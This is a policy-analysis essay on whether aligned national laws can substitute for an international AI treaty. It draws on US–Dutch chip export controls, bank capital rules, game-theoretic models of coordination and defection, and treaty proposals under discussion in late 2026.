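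The Dutch government has objected strongly, with a foreign ministry spokesperson calling such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that if the bill passed, the Netherlands would ask Washington not to enforce it, according to Stan (2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that Sjoerdsma's immediate priority was to get the bill removed from the defence package, and that he was seeking support from other European countries.

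On 3 December, the chip measures became less likely to be removed from the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed them for the first time. Faisal describes his support as the last approval the leaders needed. Negotiators had softened the rule on servicing, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned from doing so.

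### Lost sales and leaks

The cost of the existing controls to ASML is hard to measure. China provided nearly a third of the company's revenue in 2025, two years after the first Dutch controls, so the controls did not end its business there. ASML expects the share to fall to about 20% in 2026. Controls may explain some of the fall, but a share can also fall because other customers buy more. For example, if sales to China stayed at €10 billion while total sales grew from €30 billion to €50 billion, China's share would drop from a third to a fifth.

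The MATCH Act could cost far more in lost sales. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the sales at risk at up to $9 billion, but that estimate dates from October and assumes a ban on both sales and servicing. The softer servicing rule should lower the figure, depending on how often American officials approve servicing.

American companies have lost sales too. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that American toolmakers lose business to allied competitors. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), a sponsor of the bill, claims that allied companies are "backfilling" American tools. This is plausible for equipment that both American companies and allied ones such as Japan's Tokyo Electron make, but it can't explain China's purchases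 of Dutch lithography machines. The main lithography companies that the bill targets are ASML and Japan's Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, so there was hardly an American product to replace.

People get around export controls even when governments match them. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in foreign data centres without importing them, which one of the bills tries to stop. Both problems would remain even if the Netherlands copied every American rule on equipment.

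In the longer run, controls may also encourage China to make its own machines. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would only speed this up. ASML has an interest in saying so, but it could still be right, because China has a reason to replace foreign machines whenever it expects to lose access to them, even if the current controls are mild. Governments have to weigh how long the controls delay China against the lost sales, and those that profit from the sales will judge this differently from those that don't.

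### How voluntary was the matching?

The Dutch controls of 2023 meet the formal definition of regulatory synchronisation. The government acted under its own law, chose its own list of equipment and gave its own reasons, which Digital Policy Alert lists as preventing undesirable military uses, avoiding long-term strategic dependence and keeping the Netherlands' lead in technology. The last two concern industrial policy as much as security, which suggests that the Dutch wanted some of the controls for their own purposes.

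But they chose under pressure, because the United States had already shown in 2022 that it would regulate foreign-made goods. Stan notes that the Netherlands criticised American restrictions in 2023 but still introduced its own that year. A government that expects a foreign country to regulate its largest company may prefer to regulate the company itself, and having its own controls at least allowed the Dutch government to decide on licences under Dutch law.

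The quantum controls of 2024 look much more voluntary than the controls on chipmaking equipment. Many countries acted before the American rule, the penalty for not matching it was small, and few of them had a company with as much to lose as ASML. Shared concern about military uses seems to have been enough, once governments had a way around Russia's veto. American leverage mattered more for chipmaking equipment, where the losses were larger and fell on a few companies. Side payments played a minor part in both cases. The MATCH Act describes a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" as the most sustainable path to alignment, but it only requires officials to outline and assess such incentives, while the penalties are mandatory.

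If the act passes and the Netherlands adopts matching controls within 150 days, the two countries' rules will appear synchronised, but the Dutch will have had little say over whether ASML faces the restrictions. They will mainly have decided which government issues the licences. *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that French President Emmanuel Macron has called for European solidarity with member states under economic pressure. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "extremely unwise" and plans to raise it with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami.

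## When aligned laws can replace a treaty

The Netherlands matched American export controls at some risk to ASML's sales. The EU and Britain, however, delayed bank capital rules they had already agreed to, because the United States was late with its own. No treaty required any of these governments to act, but that seems to have mattered much less than what they could gain by diverging and whether others would notice.

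The table compares the eight cases on these points. Banking takes two rows because capital rules and settlement dates turned out so differently.

| Case | What governments aligned | Main driver | Who moved first | Gain from defecting | Could others see compliance? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state frontier laws | Definitions, safety frameworks, incident types | Industry pressure in New York; hopes of a national standard in Illinois | California | Small | Statutes yes, enforcement barely | So far, though California may move on |
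| Definitions and compute thresholds | OECD wording; 10^26 operations | A ready-made text, and trade | OECD for the wording, US federal government for the number | Small for wording, larger for thresholds | Wording yes, actual compute no | Yes, but both are eroding |
| Laws modelled on the EU's | Risk categories, rarely penalties | A ready-made model, tempered by its cost | EU | Moderate | Statutes yes, enforcement too recent | In South Korea; bills lapsed or stalled in Canada, Chile and Brazil |
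| Delays in Britain and the EU | Timing, in Britain's case | Reported fears about investment in Britain; late standards in the EU | United States, by holding back | Large, which was the reason to wait | Yes | Britain still has no bill |
| Joint testing of models | Methods and guidance | Need for comparable results | United States, Britain and Singapore | Small | Published results yes, secret questions no | Yes, without legal force |
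| Incident reporting | Definitions among the states; a common form between the EU and the OECD | Comparable reports | EU and California, separately | Small | Barely, because reports are confidential | Too early to tell |
| Bank capital | Minimum standards | Fear of crises and unfair competition | Basel Committee members, jointly | Large | Dates yes, softer rules barely | Partly |
| Settlement dates | One start date | Cost of mismatched dates | United States and its neighbours | None | Yes | On schedule for 2027 |
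| Export controls | Chipmaking and quantum equipment | American pressure, shared security fears | United States for chips, several allies for quantum | Large | Large machines yes, smuggled chips no | So far, under strain |

The two financial rows are the most useful to compare because many of the same governments dealt with both, but only the capital rules let a country gain by adopting them late or quietly weakening its version.

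Export controls don't fit this pattern well. The Netherlands had a lot to gain from setting looser rules than the US but still matched the American ones, probably because the US could have punished it. Nine roughly judged cases can't prove a rule, and most of the AI laws have been in force for less than a year or not at all.

### Promises without a treaty

Governments often cooperate without treaties. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation. They need no ratification, and governments can reach them quickly and quietly and change them later. But a government stakes less of its reputation on a promise that few people know about.

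Governments often weaken their international commitments by leaving out monitoring or a way to settle disputes. The legal scholar Guzman finds this puzzling because international law offers few ways to enforce a commitment, so one would expect governments to make each one as credible as possible.

A common view is that weaker commitments are easier to make. Legal theorists call an agreement "hard" if it is binding and precise and lets a third party, such as a court, interpret it. "Soft" agreements lack some of these features. They intrude less on sovereignty and leave more room to learn when nobody is sure which rules will work, as is the case with AI.

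Aligned laws can be hard law for companies but soft between governments. California's act is hard law for a developer because its duties are fairly precise and the attorney general can sue. Between California and New York, it is softer than an informal agreement because neither state promised the other anything. A treaty often has the opposite weakness, because it binds governments but may not bind a company until each government passes a law. Aligned laws apply to companies without that extra step, but they don't commit governments to staying aligned.

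Governments can supply part of that promise by making their conduct conditional on the other side's. In 1981 the Reagan administration said it "would not undercut" SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union that the United States had never ratified, as long as the Soviets did the same. Lipson records that Reagan restated the policy in June 1985, after years of criticising the treaty and accusing the Soviets of breaking it. The Soviets denied breaking it and made accusations of their own.

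This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to do without a treaty, but the two sides had already negotiated a detailed text and were monitoring each other's weapons. Governments have no such text or monitoring for frontier AI.

### Choosing a common form

Two simple games show when governments need more than aligned laws. In both, A and B are jurisdictions, and each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

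In the form game, A and B each choose a form for incident reports. Each prefers its own design, but both would rather share a form than have two.

| | B uses A's form | B uses B's form |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's form** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's form** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both use A's form, B gets 2 and would get 0 by switching alone. A would also lose by switching alone. Either would lose in the same way if both used B's form, so once they share a form, neither has a reason to abandon it alone. Game theorists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium.

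The difficulty is choosing which form to share. If A and B choose at the same moment without talking, the game has an equilibrium in which each picks its own form with probability 3/5. They then choose different forms 52% of the time, and each gets 1.2 on average. B would do better to accept A's form and get 2.

A can solve the problem by enacting its form first and letting B copy it, which is roughly how California's definitions spread. Moving first has more influence when A has a large market, because companies and regulators in a small jurisdiction lose more from a mismatch. Crum distinguishes jurisdictions that set rules from those that take them, and asks whether they see each other as competitors or partners. In the form game, even a jurisdiction that takes rules gains from matching.

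Lipson warns against calling every shared expectation cooperation, because each side may just be doing what suits it. In the form game each side is doing that, so a treaty would add little, though it might help if one side later wanted everyone to move to a new form.

### Requiring a costly safeguard

In the safeguard game, A and B each decide whether to require developers to take an expensive safety measure, such as months of testing before release. Both are better off if both require it, but a country that requires it alone loses investment to the other.

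| | B requires it | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires it** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B requires the safeguard, A gets 4 by refusing and 3 by requiring it. If B refuses, A gets 1 by refusing and 0 by requiring it. A therefore does better by refusing in either case, and so does B. Both refuse and get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had required the safeguard. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and copying each other's statutes doesn't solve it, because either side can repeal its law or stop enforcing it.

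The European Commission faced a similar situation in September 2026. According to New York Times reporting that Uuk summarises, the commissioners hesitated over stricter AI rules because of what the rules might cost if other countries did not follow.

### What a trigger clause changes

A trigger clause can remove the temptation to let the other jurisdiction regulate alone. Suppose A passes a law that requires the safeguard but takes effect only when B adopts a matching rule. Both get 3 if B adopts the rule and 1 if it refuses, since A's law then never takes effect. B can no longer get 4 by leaving the safeguard to A, so it does better to agree. A risks nothing by passing the law, because the worst it can get is the 1 it would have had anyway.

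If two legislatures each write a trigger clause that delays their own rule until the other's takes effect, neither rule will ever take effect. To avoid this, each clause should require only that the other legislature has passed its law, and both laws should name the same start date.

The clause also works only if A can see what B does. Suppose B copies the law and quietly leaves it unenforced. A's duty takes effect, so A gets 0 and B gets 4. Let d be the probability that A finds out before it has lost anything and suspends its own rule, which returns both to 1. By cheating, B can expect

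4 × (1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d.

B gets 3 by enforcing its law honestly, so it does better by cheating whenever d is below 1/3. With d = 0.2, B expects 3.4 from cheating, and A expects only 0.2, less than it would get without its law.

Anyone can read a foreign statute, but it is much harder to tell whether officials enforce it. *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2010), a study of nearly 200 treaties, notes that lack of information about performance is often a major barrier to cooperation. A treaty doesn't automatically remove that barrier, but it can establish inspectors with the right to check enforcement.

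Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with a training run that the company has not declared. The auditors learn whether the chip is in use without learning what it is computing. This could expose a hidden training run, but it would not show whether the developer had tested the model properly.

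### What repeated play changes

Governments deal with each other year after year, which can sustain cooperation even without a trigger clause. Suppose A and B play the safeguard game every year, and a single defection ends cooperation for good. The discount factor, δ, is the value a government puts on a payoff next year compared with the same payoff now. A government that keeps cooperating gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ).

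A government that defects gets 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year, which is worth

4 + δ ÷ (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. For example, cooperating is worth 6 and defecting 5 when δ = 0.5, but they are worth 3.75 and 4.25 when δ = 0.2.

If the other side notices a defection within a year, cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least 1/3. That should be easy to reach, since few governments care three times as much about this year as about the next. The threshold rises when detection takes longer. If a defector can collect a payoff of 4 each year for k years before anyone reacts, cooperation requires δ^k ≥ 1/3. This means δ must be at least 0.69 for three years and 0.85 for seven, which is about how long the Basel Committee took over one round of reviews.

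The prize for defecting may also be much larger than 4. For a prize of T, cooperation requires δ ≥ (T − 3) ÷ (T − 1), so a prize of 10 raises the minimum δ from 0.33 to 0.78. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, describes the United States and China as competing for AI that would give the winner an advantage no rival could match. A government that expects to win outright has little reason to fear what happens in later rounds.

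Ending cooperation for good is also a drastic threat. Carrying it out hurts the country that does so as much as the country that cheated, and a misunderstanding could trigger it. Real governments would probably want a milder response, such as suspending a rule for a year, but a milder threat deters less.

### Duties that fit neither game

Incident reporting has elements of both games. Designing the form is a coordination problem, but the duty to report puts some burden on companies, since reports can embarrass them and expose them to penalties. A country that requires reports learns about accidents even if no other country requires them. Its payoff from acting alone is therefore well above 0, and it may not need a partner.

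Testing creates a different complication, because developers usually sell the same model in many countries. If A finds a dangerous ability and the developer fixes it, B is safer too without doing the testing. A doesn't necessarily lose by this, but it does if the developer decides to release its models elsewhere first. Neither game covers that decision, because neither includes companies as players.

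The two jurisdictions may also be very unequal. Kenya has no frontier developer to lose, so a testing duty would drive away little investment, though developers might withhold their models. The United States could lose far more, and it has far more influence over whether the duty achieves anything.

Governments' beliefs about the danger can change the payoffs. Suppose ministers conclude that an untested model anywhere could cause a catastrophe at home. Refusing the safeguard while the other country requires it might then be worth 2 instead of 4. If B requires it, A now does better to require it too. Both could still end up with 1 if neither trusts the other to act, but they no longer have a reason to cheat. Shared evidence about what models can do might therefore help more than a clever legal clause, but Wilkinson and colleagues point out that allies and rivals still disagree over basic facts.

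### First step, substitute or distraction?

Belfield sees aligned national laws as a step towards international oversight. His 2024 plan starts with national rules for training and testing frontier models. An international agency would then grow out of the network of national AI institutes, gradually harmonise those rules, monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. In the final stage, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

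Access to chips works as a reward in the safeguard game. If it adds r to a country's payoff for requiring the safeguard, whatever the other country does, the country gets 3 + r by requiring it and 4 by refusing when the other requires it. When the other refuses, it gets r by requiring the safeguard and 1 by refusing. Requiring the safeguard is therefore the better choice whenever r is above 1. The plan gives Washington little incentive, though, because American companies design the leading chips.

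Belfield expected countries to build these institutions over years or decades, closing loopholes and harmonising standards as they went. Since then, the national institutes have tested models together, but President Trump revoked the American reporting rule that Belfield had counted among the first steps. Schwab and colleagues support a modest version of the argument, as they think countries can close gaps in their own laws before anyone agrees on which AI capabilities to prohibit.

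Others expect aligned practice to achieve much of what a treaty would. Schwab and colleagues summarise an account by Cyrus Hodes of "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments become shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. This is believable for forms, definitions and test methods, but less so for expensive safeguards, given that bank supervisors with decades of practice still couldn't hold their members to a deadline.

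People who want binding limits may regard aligning laws as a distraction. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) lists in its title three possible relationships between the two kinds of law: alternatives, complements and antagonists. Antagonism is a real risk for AI. When New York matched California's act, it replaced a ban on unsafe releases with duties that are mostly about disclosure. A government that adopts the shared text can say it has dealt with the problem, and companies can argue that anything stricter would break the alignment.

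Still, there is little sign that aligned laws have delayed a treaty. The EU has enforced its own AI act while pushing for a global agreement. The main obstacle to a treaty is American opposition, which predates most of the aligned laws.

The theory of experimentalist governance, which Crum takes from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, suggests a different objection, that governments may align their laws too early to learn from one another's results. If every state had adopted California's 15-day reporting deadline, nobody could have learned whether New York's 72-hour deadline produces better warnings or just more false alarms.

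The objection is persuasive for deadlines and report forms, provided that regulators compare what they receive. It is much weaker for safeguards against catastrophes. A country could go years without a disaster under a bad rule, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the rule works, and one failed experiment could harm everyone else.

### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

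Anton Leicht doubts that countries without frontier developers can constrain countries with them, either by aligned laws or by treaty. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is an effective way to implement the AI Act. But he expects American developers to ask their government to help them avoid a requirement as soon as it becomes a real burden. He also questions whether the chapter achieves enough beyond SB 53 to justify the effort.

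He thinks foreign rules work best when technical officials can settle them before politicians pay attention. The EU's privacy law benefited from that lack of attention, but AI is now too prominent. He writes that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over". He also thinks foreign efforts backfire, because opponents in the United States can dismiss safety rules as European imports.

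Leicht would rather these countries protect themselves against misuse and economic disruption. Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

Leicht's argument is strong against rules that try to change how American companies develop models. It applies less to a country that copies California's incident definitions, because American developers already comply with them and nobody could plausibly call them a European import. The EU has also got further than he might have expected, since the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. But asking questions is easy, and the Commission has not yet imposed anything that would test his prediction.

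### Does agreement have to wait for a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues are pessimistic for a broader reason. They argue that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits because it could regulate its own companies, and that it currently prefers to shield them from regulation altogether. China, they argue, cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. They think better summits won't resolve this and that rapid progress may become possible only after a disaster.

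They cite the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which produced the Financial Stability Board and Basel III. They also warn that a crisis doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since the response to Covid was disjointed. In their case studies, governments responded best when they could use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems.

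They therefore recommend preparing in advance. Governments would draft treaty texts that they could adopt quickly, agree on unacceptable risks, and define in national law when officials gain emergency powers. AI safety institutes would receive formal duties in a crisis. Aligned definitions and incident reports would also be useful preparation, because officials would waste less time arguing about what had happened.

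The banking case shows that much work can remain after a crisis produces an agreement. Eighteen years after the financial crisis, fewer than half of the Basel Committee's members had the entire final package in force. Jurisdictions aligned their settlement dates, however, without a crisis to prompt them.

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for an international AI agency now. They think AI is too important for a handful of companies or powerful states to decide its direction. Wilkinson and colleagues don't want a crisis either. The two groups differ mainly on whether governments could agree to create such an agency before a crisis.

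### Proposals on the table in late 2026

Finland and Norway have made the proposal that comes closest to a new institution. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 21 September 2026), their leaders ask companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

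According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed, as did the president of the European Commission. The United States, China and Britain were not on the list. The proposed body could be the outside observer that a trigger clause needs, but a promise to "explore" one commits nobody to creating it, and the text doesn't define the thresholds.

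On 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies made a further pledge in Paris to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). Canada has separately proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and several civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back it. The board's name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which suggests that it is meant more to coordinate national regulators than to overrule them.

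Britain's Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. The G20 countries would negotiate it in 2027, and the Prime Minister's Office says that the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Britain is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead through its G20 presidency but needs the support of both the United States and China.

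The Compact could still be useful even if it contained only a shared reporting form, because countries that adopted the form would have good reason to keep it. Global Partners Digital (2026), a civil society organisation, reported that participants at an AI summit suggested standardised incident reporting as an area for progress over the next two years. But many countries would be starting almost from nothing. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

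*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported in September that Washington had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

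These talks have the strengths and weaknesses that Lipson found in informal agreements. The two presidents could reach an understanding without asking a legislature, but outsiders can't tell exactly what either promised. The incident channel is probably the most practical part. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend diplomatic back-channels modelled on the "red phones" of the Cold War, and a warning can be valuable to both sides even if they haven't agreed on what counts as an incident. But the channel requires each government to admit to accidents that its rival might never have discovered.

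American opposition remains the main obstacle to a treaty with binding limits. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has acknowledged that the US government opposes international regulation because it fears harm to innovation. It seems to object less to testing. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (June 2026) described an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release.

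In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and Uuk reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Von der Leyen sees Congress as a possible partner for talks on international AI rules but expects progress to be slow. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, so a simple majority would not be enough. Leicht doubts that even a Democratic administration would welcome European regulation of American AI companies.
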